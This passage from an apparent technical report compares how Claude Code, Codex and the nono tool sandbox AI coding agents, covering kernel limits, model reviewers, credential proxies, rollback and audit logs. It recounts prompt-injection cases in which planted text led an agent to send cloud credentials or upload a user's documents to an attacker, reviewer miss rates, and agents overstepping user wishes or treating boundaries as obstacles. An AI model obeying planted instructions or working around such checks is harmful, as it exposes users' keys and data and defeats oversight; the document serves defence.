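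#### What runs outside it

The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run in the main process, where permission rules apply instead. A sandbox rule that hides a file from the shell therefore does not hide it from the file-reading tool. Helper programs such as hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Hooks are commands the runtime starts automatically at set points in a session, and local MCP servers give the agent extra tools.

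Users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox, such as Docker, which doesn't work inside it. Anthropic points out that exempting a script in the project directory is risky because the agent can rewrite the script before running it.

Even within the writable project, the sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings, hooks and list of MCP servers, in line with NVIDIA's rule on configuration files. A command that could edit them could give itself more permissions. Ordinary write permissions don't override this protection, and the user can remove it only by switching off file restrictions altogether.

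An attacker who puts settings in a project before the developer downloads it doesn't need to make such an edit. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from a project run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up and ran a hook they contained. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by having Claude Code read and run project configuration only after the user accepts the trust prompt.

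#### Asking to run a command without it

When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In other modes, a model may review the request, the runtime may refuse it automatically, or, if the user has turned off permission checks, the command runs unchecked. A rule that allows a command in general also approves running it outside the sandbox. Someone who allowed a download tool months ago to avoid a prompt may not realise that the rule now also lets the tool run unsandboxed.

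A strict setting removes the option to retry. This matters because a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can get a command past them. Anthropic contrasts this with the first version of Cowork, its assistant for general office work, which ran the whole agent in a virtual machine and gave nothing outside it the authority to make an exception.

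### Codex's sandbox modes and approval policies

Codex turns its sandbox on by default. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux and WSL2, and its own sandbox on native Windows. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what a command can do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex stops to ask for approval.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens |
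|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Codex reads files and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| Read-only | Never | Codex can only read files |
| Workspace-write | On request | Codex edits and runs commands in the project, and asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Workspace-write | Untrusted | Codex edits in the project but asks before any command outside a small trusted set |
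| Workspace-write | Never | Codex works within the same limits and cannot ask to exceed them |
| Full access | Never | No sandbox and no prompts |

Codex recommends workspace-write mode with approval on request for folders under version control, where the developer can undo a bad edit, and read-only mode for other folders. Turning off approval prompts is much less dangerous with workspace-write than with full access, because the kernel still blocks the actions that would have triggered a prompt.

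By default, the agent can write only in the project and temporary directories. Reading is less restricted, so blocking access to a file of secrets takes an extra rule. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer permission profiles, still in beta, that make such rules easier to write. A profile can let the agent write throughout a project while denying it access to the settings files where developers often leave passwords. Codex rejects a write rule that the operating system cannot enforce.

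Commands have no network access by default. If the developer turns it on, commands can contact any address unless the developer also enables a proxy with an allowlist. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the proxy blocks host names that point to private addresses. The address behind a name can change between the check and the connection, and OpenAI acknowledges that its check reduces this risk without eliminating it. Sandlock avoids the problem by looking up the addresses once and allowing only those.

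#### Why parts of the project stay read-only

Codex keeps three folders read-only inside a writable project: `.codex`, which holds its own configuration; `.agents`; and `.git`, where the version-control program Git stores the project's history. OpenAI's documentation does not explain why, but Anthropic's reason for protecting Claude Code's settings applies equally here.

Git's folder is dangerous for a similar reason. It can contain hooks, which are programs that Git runs when somebody records a change, and configuration that names other programs to run. If a sandboxed command added a hook or changed the configuration to name a harmful program, that program would run with the developer's full permissions the next time the developer used Git in an ordinary terminal.

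Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, so an agent can still commit its changes. Codex protects the whole folder, so committing should require approval. Codex's rule is simpler and leaves less room for an oversight, but it adds a prompt to a routine development step, including for the pull request in the running example.

#### What escapes the limits in Codex

Codex applies its sandbox limits to its built-in file operations as well as to the commands it starts, whereas Claude Code relies on permission rules for its file tools. Calls to outside tools and connected apps go through approval instead. Codex always asks before a call that the tool labels as destructive, but this safeguard works only if tools label their calls accurately. The user can also write rules that let commands beginning with given text run outside the sandbox. The "python" rules that Trębacz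 and colleagues found were of this kind.

Otherwise the agent must request an exception for a particular action, and under the on-request policy the user decides. Both products also have hosted versions that run the agent on the vendor's machines. Codex's hosted version supplies secrets while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. Claude Code's hosted version keeps the code-hosting token outside the sandbox and uses a proxy to check that the agent sends changes only to the intended branch.

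### When a model approves the command

Both companies now let a model answer many of the permission prompts that users had stopped reading. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews actions before they run. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. While it is on, Claude Code suspends permission rules broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the classifier.

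When an agent in Codex asks to leave the sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second agent for review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a shortened record of the conversation, the relevant tool output and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses, the first agent gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. The turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action does not run.

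Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent is trained to complete the task, so it may treat a boundary as an obstacle. They illustrate the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask a person in 3.

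A low refusal rate is good only if the reviewer refuses the right actions, and the published tests suggest that it often does. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, for example by sending data where it should not. It also refused 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code or stealing data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the refusal rate for injections fell to 90.2%, though they say that most of the attacks it let through were not serious. Anthropic reports that auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. The two companies used different tests, so the figures do not show which reviewer is better.

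#### A judgement and a rule

As Christodorescu and colleagues pointed out, attackers can search for whatever a fallible check lets through. A kernel rule has no such gap unless the sandbox itself has a flaw. But the kernel cannot distinguish wanted actions from unwanted ones, so it blocks a harmless download from a new site and allows a harmful upload to a permitted one.

Anthropic has seen both weaknesses. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, there was no departure from the user's wishes for a model to detect. Limits on file access or network destinations would have stopped the transfer.

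The rule failed in Cowork, where the allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service. A planted file led Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service, and the sandbox correctly applied its rule and allowed the upload. Anthropic fixed the problem by narrowing the rule with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

Neither company relies on the sandbox alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox "safe but high-maintenance" because the user has to configure each new thing the agent needs. OpenAI argues that strict limits frustrate people into choosing full access, which removes the sandbox's protection entirely. A reviewer that approves reasonable exceptions may keep the sandbox in use for everything else. Anthropic also says that research by its own staff and several outside groups suggests auto mode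 is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. That is a low standard, but probably the right comparison.

Both companies describe the model as an addition to the sandbox. Anthropic recommends setting hard limits first and using the model within them, and Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Codex's defaults follow this advice more closely. Its reviewer handles exceptions to a sandbox that is already on, while Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. On the plans where auto mode is the default, a Claude Code user who keeps the default settings therefore has a model's judgement but no kernel-enforced limit on shell commands.

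Turning both on comes closer to least privilege than a fixed allowlist does. Claude names the hosts a command needs, the classifier considers them together with the command, and an approved list applies to that command alone. The proxy refuses every other host outside the standing allowlist. The model can still misjudge which hosts are reasonable, but a mistaken approval lasts only as long as the command.

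### Built-in or external sandboxes

Many agents have far fewer safety controls than Claude Code and Codex. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026, using a leaked or otherwise circulated copy for Claude Code. It places mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, at the minimal end of its range for safety controls. That program limits only how much a run may cost and how many steps it may take. Codex is at the other end, with policy rules, a model reviewer and a sandbox on three operating systems. The study describes how developers built these controls but does not test whether they withstand an attack.

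This unevenness matters to anyone who uses several agents, and doing so is becoming easier. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, one of the eleven, can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI interchangeably. A developer who switches between them and relies only on their built-in sandboxes has to maintain separate limits for each, in different formats and with different defaults.

One developer, who had used Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, gave up on doing so. OpenCode has no sandbox of its own, and he ran it in a container. His build tools for the Go programming language kept their caches in unusual places, and a code checker and another tool kept theirs elsewhere. The built-in sandboxes blocked some of these locations, and none were available in the container until he added them one by one. He found the agents' own rules hard or impossible to adjust for every tool, and said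 they often broke.

He now starts Codex and OpenCode under nono with one shared list of permitted paths, and has turned off Codex's sandbox but kept its approval prompts. He had not yet moved Claude Code to nono. He could also discard the container script he had been maintaining, though OpenCode needed a workaround for projects reached through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). He said time would tell whether nono was worth it. His complaints are about convenience, and one person's experience is weak evidence of which arrangement is more secure.

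The security argument for an external sandbox is that it can confine the runtime itself, along with the hooks, MCP servers and file tools that Claude Code's sandbox leaves out, so a bug in the runtime exposes less. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its own separately available sandbox software when users want one boundary around everything.

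An outer sandbox around the whole agent has to permit everything the runtime needs, including contacting the model provider and reading its own login details. Unless that sandbox can distinguish between programs, every command the agent runs gets the same access. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a development container with its inner sandbox off, a malicious project could steal Codex's credentials. A built-in sandbox can give a test suite less access than the runtime that started it, and can prompt the user about a single command.

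Using both the built-in sandbox and an external one would combine these advantages, but the two often conflict. Bubblewrap may fail to start in an ordinary container, and Claude Code's workaround weakens the inner sandbox. On Linux, Landlock also conflicts with bubblewrap, because bubblewrap builds its view of the file system by mounting directories, which a process under Landlock's file rules cannot do. A developer who confines the whole agent with Landlock will therefore usually have to turn off the built-in sandbox and use the external one to set any different permissions for the agent and its tools.

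## How nono confines files and processes

nono confines the whole agent, including its runtime, and lets a developer set limits for different agents in one format. Luke Hinds released it in February 2026. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News under the name decodebytes, he wrote that he had built it "in response to the openclaw carnage", after attacks on servers running the OpenClaw assistant. According to Help Net Security, he built Sigstore at Red Hat and founded nolabs with Stephen Parkinson. nono runs on Linux and macOS, and on Windows only inside WSL2.

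Hinds claimed in *Introducing nono* that once nono applies its restrictions, "there's no API to escape them", even for nono itself. At the time, nono restricted its own process with Landlock or Seatbelt and then ran the agent in that process. The kernel kept the restrictions in place, and no part of nono ran outside them. Later versions added a supervisor that stays outside the sandbox and can give the agent more access, which makes the claim harder to defend.

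### The library and the command-line tool

nono consists of a core library and a command-line tool built on it. The library applies a list of permissions to a process and sets no policy of its own. nono's library documentation calls it "a pure sandboxing primitive". An application that uses the library has to list every path the confined process needs, including system directories such as `/usr`, or ordinary programs won't start. The command-line tool supplies the policy, in the form of profiles, lists of sensitive paths and prompts for the user.

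The tool rejects some dangerous combinations of rules, such as one that grants access to the whole home directory on Linux. These checks are in the tool's code, not the library's, so a developer who builds the library into another product has to write equivalent ones.

The library handles some differences between kernels. For signals and abstract Unix sockets, nono's Landlock code in version 0.57.0 distinguishes the restrictions the caller requested from those the kernel will enforce. It returns an error if the kernel can't enforce a restriction that nono treats as mandatory, which is stricter than the best-effort approach in Landlock's documentation. The code's list of Landlock features ends with those of Linux 6.12, so it omits the control over path-based sockets added in 7.1.

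### A profile, line by line

A profile is a settings file in JSON, a common text format. For the developer with the failing test, a short one could look like this:

```json
{
  "extends": "nolabs-ai/opencode",
  "meta": { "name": "shop-tests" },
  "groups": { "include": ["python_runtime"] },
  "filesystem": { "allow": ["~/work/shop", "~/.cache/pip"] }
}
```

- `extends` takes the profile that nolabs publishes for the OpenCode agent as a starting point. The new profile inherits its rules, so the developer doesn't have to find out which files OpenCode needs.
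- `meta` gives the profile a name.
- `groups` adds a built-in group of rules, in this case for running Python. A group can allow reading, writing or both for each path, and can also protect paths. Some groups apply only to Linux or only to macOS.
- `filesystem` lets the agent read and write the project and the cache where Python's package installer keeps its downloads, along with everything beneath those two directories.

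The cloud key is outside every allowed directory, so the kernel blocks the agent from opening it even though the profile doesn't mention the key.

nono's README describes OpenCode under its standard profile as having access to the current directory "and nothing else". That can't be literally true, because OpenCode also has to read system files in order to run. A developer who wants to know what an agent can reach has to look at the inherited rules and groups as well as the few lines in their own file.

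In *RFC*, a proposal to make the built-in groups editable, Hinds wrote that users often had trouble because a built-in profile did not cover a path on their machine. They could add paths, extend a profile or replace it, but the groups were part of the nono program, and changing one required a new release. The developer with the unusual Go caches had the same kind of problem with other sandboxes.

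nolabs now publishes ready-made profiles in an online registry, and a command creates an editable profile that inherits from one of them. The published profiles can include network allowlists, hooks and skills as well as file rules. Anyone who installs one is therefore trusting its publisher with a good deal more than a list of directories.

### One run from start to exit

With a profile like this, a supervised run goes roughly as follows:

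1. nono reads the profile, adds the rules it inherits and includes any paths the user supplied on the command line.
2. It finds the real location of each path by following symbolic links. If an allowed path in a group doesn't exist, nono skips it, but it keeps rules that protect paths which don't exist yet.
3. It checks the rules for conflicts and refuses to start if it finds one it cannot enforce.
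4. It splits into two processes. The parent becomes the supervisor and keeps the user's full permissions, while the child prepares to run the agent.
5. The child applies the Landlock ruleset or Seatbelt profile to itself and then starts the agent.
6. The agent starts shells, tests and other programs, all of which inherit its limits.
7. When the agent exits, the user can inspect the record of the session and, if nono took snapshots, restore files.

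The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because if nono restricted itself before splitting, the supervisor would inherit the same limits and could not open anything the agent couldn't. In version 0.62.0, nono's launch code therefore applies the sandbox before the split only in direct mode.

In direct mode, nono works much as it did at launch. It restricts its own process and runs the command there, leaving no parent process running. This suits scripts that pass data from one program to another. Hinds's original claim also holds best in this mode, since there is no supervisor from which to request more access.

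Resolving links in step 2 prevents a mismatch between the path a user sees and the file the kernel opens. If `~/work/shop` is a link to a directory on another disk, nono grants access to that directory. Changing the link later does not give the agent access to a different directory.

Soon after nono's release, a reader on Hacker News suggested that an agent with a shell could evade the sandbox by writing a short Python or Bash program. Hinds replied that it could not, because the kernel applies the same restrictions to every child process (the inheritance in step 6). He was right about file access, since a program the agent writes can't open any files that the agent couldn't already open.

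nono also puts the runtime itself on the untrusted side of the boundary, together with its file tools and the hooks and local MCP servers it starts. The user still has to trust the kernel, the supervisor and whoever wrote the profile. nono can also give individual tools narrower sandboxes than the one around the whole session.

### When the supervisor opens a file

A fixed list of paths is inconvenient when a task turns out to need a file that isn't on it. The developer's test might load sample orders from `~/fixtures/orders.json`, which is outside the project. With Landlock alone, the test fails, and the developer has to add the path and start again.

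On Linux, nono can use seccomp's user notification as a second layer. When the test tries to open the file, the supervisor can prompt the developer to allow or refuse it. If the developer allows it, the supervisor opens the file and passes the descriptor to the test, which continues as though its own call had succeeded. If the developer refuses, the call fails.

The Landlock ruleset never changes. It doesn't block the file, because the supervisor opened the file outside the sandbox. The descriptor gives access only to that file, and another attempt to open something outside the list needs a new decision.

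This makes the claim from the launch only partly true. The process can never loosen its own kernel restrictions, but it can receive a file that those restrictions would have blocked. In August 2026, nono's library README still described the sandbox as having "no API to expand permissions" once applied, while the library documentation listed a module for "runtime capability expansion". The two descriptions are compatible if "permissions" means only the kernel rules. A developer deciding whether to trust nono with a cloud key is more likely to care which files the agent can obtain.

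nono's documentation for version 0.3.0 distinguished the project from sandboxes that "intercept and filter operations", but its second layer now does both. That layer is still sounder than a filter in the runtime, because the kernel intercepts the operations and Landlock refuses anything the supervisor hasn't opened.

#### What this requires of the supervisor

nono's supervisor has the user's full permissions, so like any such supervisor, it can become a confused deputy. Every feature that lets the agent send requests to the supervisor also gives a hostile program another way to influence it.

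Confinement also depends on the person answering the prompts. A prompt about one named file is easier to judge than one about a long shell command, and it appears only when the agent tries to go beyond its profile. But Anthropic's experience with permission prompts suggests that people will approve most of them. Withdrawing approval after the agent has read a file doesn't help, because the contents are already in the agent's memory and may be on their way to the model provider.

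nono refuses some requests whatever the user might want. nono's source code for version 0.59.0 protects `~/.nono`, the directory where the tool keeps its own state, and the supervisor checks requests against it. Without that protection, an agent could tamper with the data nono relies on to control and record it. The tool also rejects a profile that grants access to anything inside that directory.

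The library passes other requests for a decision to an "approval backend" that the application supplies. The command-line tool can prompt the user in the terminal, while a company running agents on a server could decide by a written policy. "Supervised by nono" can therefore mean anything from review by a careful person to automatic approval of everything.

macOS gives ordinary programs no equivalent of seccomp's notifications. A program there would have to contact the supervisor itself, which existing tools such as compilers and test runners have no reason to do. On a Mac, it is therefore more important to get the profile right before starting.

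### Protecting `~/.ssh` inside an allowed directory

By default, nono treats `~/.ssh`, where developers usually keep their login keys, as sensitive, along with cloud credentials and shell configuration. Protecting these files is simple if the profile allows access only to the project, but becomes difficult if somebody grants access to the whole home directory, perhaps because an agent kept failing on missing paths.

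Landlock can't exclude one directory from a larger grant, so on Linux nono rejects rules that protect a path inside an allowed directory. Version 0.48.0 compares every protected path with every allowed directory before starting the agent. If it finds a conflict, it prints the conflict with instructions to remove one of the rules or reorganise the permissions, and does not start the agent.

Refusing to start is annoying, but it is safer than letting Landlock allow the whole home directory and relying on the supervisor alone to refuse requests for files in `~/.ssh`. Landlock would then permit access to the keys, so any request that reached the kernel without a correct decision from the supervisor would succeed.

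nono has a similar safeguard for machines where the home directory is inside the system's temporary directory, as in some test environments. nono normally lets agents write to the temporary directory. On Linux, keeping that general grant would expose the protected files too, so nono drops it and warns the user. Tools that need temporary files may then stop working until somebody grants a narrower path.

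#### The macOS version

On a Mac, nono can allow access to the home directory while protecting `~/.ssh` inside it, because Seatbelt supports rules that deny access. nono blocks programs from reading the contents of protected files or writing to them, but programs can still see metadata, such as whether a file exists, since many tools check for a file before deciding what to do. nono applies the rules both to the path as written and to the real location behind any symbolic link.

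Seatbelt treats connecting to a Unix socket as network access, so a rule against reading or writing the socket's file doesn't stop a program from connecting to it. nono therefore adds a network rule for each protected path. The rule applies even if another program creates the socket after the sandbox starts, but it covers only that exact path.

In Seatbelt, a later rule usually overrides an earlier one. According to the source, however, nono's developers found that a later rule allowing all kinds of reading does not override an earlier rule against reading file contents, so they had to write exceptions that name the same specific type of operation as the earlier rule. A project like nono has to discover such behaviour by testing, and a macOS update could change it.

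nono protects its own directory, `~/.nono`, differently on Linux and macOS. On Linux, it refuses to grant access to any directory that contains `~/.nono`, including the whole home directory. On macOS, a profile can opt in to such a grant, and nono then adds Seatbelt rules to protect nono's own files. A profile written on macOS may therefore fail on Linux.

#### Deliberate exceptions

Some tasks need a protected path, such as the cloud provider's configuration for an agent that manages cloud servers. nono's `bypass_protection` setting removes the protection but does not grant access. The user has to grant access to the path separately, and a general grant from a system group doesn't count. On macOS, nono restores only the kind of access that the user granted, so permission to read a file does not become permission to change it.

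macOS and Linux also differ when a user allows a protected directory itself, such as `~/.ssh`. On macOS, without the bypass setting, the protective rule overrides the grant, which then gives no access to file contents. On Linux, the conflict check in version 0.48.0 looks only for protected paths beneath an allowed directory, so the grant takes effect unless another check rejects it. A user who names `~/.ssh` presumably does so on purpose, but the same line in a shared profile can expose keys on Linux and not on macOS.

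nono's tool marks its group of rules for credentials as required, so a profile can't remove the whole group. It can still make exceptions for particular paths. Anyone reviewing a profile from a colleague or the registry should look for bypass settings first.

Protecting files inside the project is still awkward on Linux. If the profile had a rule to protect Git's hooks, nono would not start, because the hooks are inside an allowed directory. The profile would instead have to list the other parts of the project separately.

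### Blocking commands by name

Early versions of nono also blocked certain commands by name. The documentation for version 0.33 listed commands for deleting files, formatting disks, changing permissions and gaining administrator rights, including `rm`, `mkfs`, `chmod` and `sudo`. A user could allow a blocked command for a single run or in a profile.

A program's name is a poor guide to what it can do. Python can delete files without using `rm`, and so can a build tool or a test. Wang and Zheng's warning about renamed tools also applies. The documentation describes the block as applying at start-up, which suggests that nono checked the command it was asked to run but not every command the agent issued later. This check may have caught a careless command in a script, but it was not a boundary against hostile code.

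The list also blocked legitimate work. Agents routinely delete temporary files and change file permissions, often for good reasons. Blocking `rm` everywhere prevents an agent from deleting a build file as well as a home directory, while a file rule can allow the first and block the second based on location.

Hinds's launch post described a stronger layer beneath the names, in which the kernel blocked deletion even in allowed directories and the user could not turn this off. That rule had changed by version 0.33, whose documentation shows a user allowing `rm` and deleting a temporary file. In version 0.48.0 on macOS, nono can prohibit deletion in general and then permit it wherever the agent may write. On Linux, Landlock allows or refuses deletion for each directory. These rules are more practical, but a misdirected delete command can now damage the project.

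The documentation for version 0.33 called the overrides temporary and recommended narrower file and network rules instead. By June 2026, the source code for version 0.64.1 included warnings that command blocking was deprecated. The project has since moved to policies under which nono starts a named tool in its own sandbox. The tool's name still determines which policy applies, but the kernel limits what the tool can do once it is running.

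### Snapshots and rollback

In a later Hacker News post, Hinds described protecting the host from an agent as "largely solved" and said nono focused more on protecting the workspace. The distinction is useful, though his claim about the host seems optimistic. A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project also allows bad edits, so the user needs a way to undo mistakes within the allowed directories.

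nono can save a snapshot of the files before the agent changes them, if the user asks for this when starting the run. It stores each file under a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. Two identical files have the same hash, so nono needs to store only one copy. If the agent then deletes half the source code, the user can restore it from the snapshot.

The snapshots also use a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With four files, nono hashes each file, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two new results together to produce a final value called the root. Changing a single character in any file changes the root, so nono can recalculate it to detect whether a stored snapshot has changed since it was recorded.

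That check detects damage and partial tampering, but it does not by itself stop someone who can rewrite both the files and the recorded root. The agent shouldn't be able to do this, because nono keeps it out of `~/.nono`, but another program running outside the sandbox under the user's account could.

The March 2026 README overstated what rollback can do by advertising it as a way to "undo everything the agent did". According to nono's documentation for version 0.9.0, snapshots left out `.git`, `target`, `node_modules` and similar directories, which the documentation described as "regenerable", along with any directory containing more than 10,000 files. These exclusions keep nono from stalling on large projects.

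That description fits `node_modules`, which holds downloaded packages, and `target`, which holds compiled code, much better than it fits `.git`. If the agent damages the project's history, the developer can download another copy, but commits that existed only on that laptop may be gone. A rollback that omits `.git` would also leave a malicious hook in place.

Rollback can't reverse anything outside the saved directories either. If the agent sent the cloud key to an attacker, deleted a remote database or opened a pull request containing a password, restoring the local files won't undo it. The developer still has to replace the key and repair the remote system.

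Sandlock can hold file changes in a separate layer until somebody accepts them, whereas nono lets the agent change the real files and restores them afterwards. Sandlock's approach gives more protection in the period before nono restores the files, when an editor, a backup service or a running web server may already have used the bad version. nono's approach is simpler for tools that expect ordinary files, and users don't have to decide whether to accept the changes after every successful run.

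### The audit log

nono keeps an audit log of supervised sessions by default, though the user can turn it off. It can help a developer work out what happened after a run, such as which command nono started and what the supervisor decided. nono's launch code in version 0.62.0 also works with hashes and an "executable identity", apparently to record exactly which program it started. A name such as `python` would be weaker evidence, because two machines can have different programs under that name.

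The log is an incomplete record of what the agent did. When Landlock allows a process to open a file, the kernel can handle the request without involving the supervisor. Reads and writes through an open file descriptor do not go through the supervisor either. A log with no suspicious entries therefore doesn't prove that the agent left a file alone or that nothing leaked, because actions the profile allows may not be logged.

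Version 0.64.1 has separate modules for audit integrity and an audit ledger. As with the snapshots, integrity checks can show that somebody altered a saved record only if the value used for comparison is out of the attacker's reach. For a company investigation, a copy on another machine would be much stronger evidence than a log kept under the developer's own account.

The log can also contain passwords or tokens, since these sometimes appear in commands and web requests. The core library removes them on a "best-effort" basis, according to its documentation, before the tool writes diagnostics or audit records, so some may remain. A team that collects these logs centrally should restrict access to them.

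## How nono handles credentials, network access and individual tools

File rules can keep an agent away from the cloud key in the home directory, but an agent needs some keys to do its job. It has to log in to the company that serves the model and, for the developer with the failing test, open a pull request. People usually supply these keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts and passes on to every program it starts. The agent, the test suite and any malicious package that the tests load can all read these keys and send them to any host they can reach. Luke Hinds describes the potential damage as "the full scope of that key" in a Hacker News post.

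nono originally put keys in the agent's environment and then erased its own copy from memory. A reader of Hinds's launch post objected that this would not help if the agent read the variable straight away and sent it out, and argued that filtering network traffic mattered more than protecting memory. That was a fair criticism, although a filter doesn't stop a leak through a host that the agent is allowed to contact. Hinds's later answer was to keep the real key out of the sandbox.

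### One request with a phantom token

nono gives the agent a phantom token, a stand-in that works only at the credential proxy on the same machine. The proxy is a process outside the sandbox that adds the real key to approved requests. A request to the model provider goes like this:

1. At the start of the session, nono starts the proxy as part of its supervisor and generates a random token. It gives the agent this token in place of the key, and a port on the local machine in place of the provider's address.
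2. The agent sends its request to that port, with the phantom token attached. The standard OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini libraries need no changes, because they read the provider's address from an environment variable.
3. The proxy checks the token. The comparison takes the same time however much of the token is correct, so a program can't guess it piece by piece by timing the refusals.
4. The proxy removes the token, adds the real key and sends the request to the provider over an encrypted connection. Help Net Security lists the operating system's keychain, 1Password, Bitwarden and Kubernetes Secrets as places where nono can fetch the key.
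5. The provider's reply comes back to the agent through the proxy.

Other projects use much the same design. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy for the company's Hermes agent, and fnox's *Credential proxy* describes one for a secrets manager. fnox also lets the user choose what the stand-in key looks like, because some libraries check a key's format before sending it.

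A stolen phantom token is of very little use to an attacker. The provider doesn't recognise it, an attacker on another machine can't reach the local proxy, and the token stops working when the session ends. If the planted instruction made the agent publish the token it uses as its model key, the developer would not have to replace the real key.

Hinds goes further, writing that even if an attacker takes over the agent completely, "there's nothing worth stealing". But the attacker could still steal the source code and any passwords in the project's settings files. A hijacked agent can also use the permitted service through the proxy until the session ends. Without seeing the real key, it could run up a bill with the model provider, or delete records if that key allows deletion.

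Checking the token also blocks uploads like the one in the Cowork attack, because a request that carried the attacker's key instead of the session's token would fail at step 3.

This method doesn't suit credentials that are used for signing. A program that uses Amazon's cloud normally signs each request with its secret key and never sends the key itself, so a proxy would have to calculate the signature rather than just replace a token. SSH keys also work by signing, so they need separate arrangements.

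#### Real keys in the environment

In a talk abstract on the Open Source Security Foundation's site (OpenSSF, 2026), nono's speaker states that "Real credentials never exist inside the agent's execution context." That describes phantom tokens, but a profile can also configure nono to put a real key in the environment.

*Sandboxing AI Sessions*, a guide by the Swiss company VSHN for its own engineers, has nono read a GitHub token from the keychain and place it in a variable that the agent and all its tools can read. To limit the damage if the token is stolen, VSHN tells engineers to give it read-only access to only the repositories they work on. An attacker could still read private code until somebody revoked the token, but couldn't change anything.

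### Filtering by host

Many hosts an agent contacts, such as public package registries, need no key. To reach one, the program asks nono's proxy to open a tunnel to it by name. The proxy checks the name against the profile's allowlist, then passes encrypted data in both directions without reading it.

nono's documentation for version 0.64.1 also describes a list of forbidden cloud metadata addresses. A machine rented from a cloud provider can often ask one of these addresses for temporary credentials, so an agent that reached it might obtain a key that nobody had put in a file or a variable. Companies that send all their traffic through a central proxy can connect nono to it, and nono still enforces the list of forbidden addresses.

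Hinds writes that nono, like Sandlock, fixes the address behind a host name, so a later change to the name has no effect.

Host rules are coarse for a large service. If the allowlist includes `api.github.com`, an agent with a valid token can read or change anything on GitHub that the token allows. A developer who only wants the agent to open a pull request in one repository can't set that limit with a list of host names.

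### Filtering by method and path

A web request has a method, which is the kind of action, and a path, which identifies the target. `GET` normally reads something, `POST` often creates something, and `DELETE` removes something. A filter that checks both method and path can be much more precise. For example, Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to comment on issue 745. It would need one rule to read that issue and another to post to the issue's list of comments.

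The method and path of a request to a secure site are encrypted. Hoop, which makes a gateway for access to company systems, explains that a program using an ordinary proxy encrypts its traffic all the way to the destination, so the proxy receives only ciphertext. The proxy has to decrypt the request to filter it by path.

A program normally detects this kind of interception because it requires the destination to present a certificate signed by an authority it trusts. nono therefore creates a temporary certificate authority for each session and sets environment variables that make the agent's programs trust it. When a program connects to a host that needs detailed rules, the proxy creates a certificate for that host and decrypts the request. It checks the method and path, replaces the phantom token with the real key, and sends the request to the host over a new encrypted connection.

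nono's source documentation for version 0.61.0 sets several limits on this:

- The proxy decrypts traffic only for hosts that have path rules or a credential to add. Other traffic stays encrypted from end to end.
- Some programs accept only a particular certificate or authority for a site, and reject nono's. The proxy then drops the connection and records the failure. It doesn't fall back to an unfiltered tunnel, so it fails closed.
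- The authority's private key exists only in memory, and nono destroys it when the proxy shuts down.
- Decrypted connections use version 1.1 of HTTP, the web's request protocol. Tools that require version 2 won't work on these routes.

When nono's proxy decrypts traffic, it handles readable requests and real keys. According to the proxy documentation, it also runs outside the sandbox, in the supervisor process. A flaw in how it reads a hostile request could therefore do more harm than a flaw in a proxy that only forwards encrypted data. Nous Research similarly says that its own proxy's protection fails if an attacker steals the certificate authority's key or redirects traffic to a proxy they control.

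Path rules also don't restrict what a request contains, so an agent that is allowed to create a pull request can put a password in it.

### How the kernel keeps traffic on the proxy

The agent's programs find the proxy through environment variables, but a hostile program can ignore those variables. nono therefore uses a network mode that lets the confined process connect only to the proxy's port on the local machine. A program that tries to contact a site directly gets an error from the kernel, even if the site is on the allowlist.

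Seatbelt can express that rule directly, but a Landlock rule for the proxy's port would also permit connections to the same port on other machines. To enforce the documented limit on Linux, something else, such as the supervisor, must therefore also check the destination.

The same restriction can block useful connections on the developer's own machine. In *Build your nono profiles with a Wizard*, Niklas (2026) describes forgetting to list local ports in a custom profile. The agent then couldn't open the web application it was supposed to build.

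### Separate sandboxes for tools

All the programs in an agent's sandbox normally share the same permissions. If the session has a phantom token for GitHub, the test suite can use it, and so can a malicious package inside the test suite. The package can't steal the real token, but it can send requests through the proxy. The developer wants the agent to open a pull request but has no reason to let the tests do so.

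nono's README describes tool sandboxing as a way to separate these permissions. When the agent calls a controlled tool, a broker outside the agent's sandbox starts the tool in its own sandbox, with its own rules for files and network access and its own credentials. The tool doesn't inherit the agent's permissions, even for the current directory, unless its policy grants them. According to Help Net Security, the tool's permissions expire when the call finishes.

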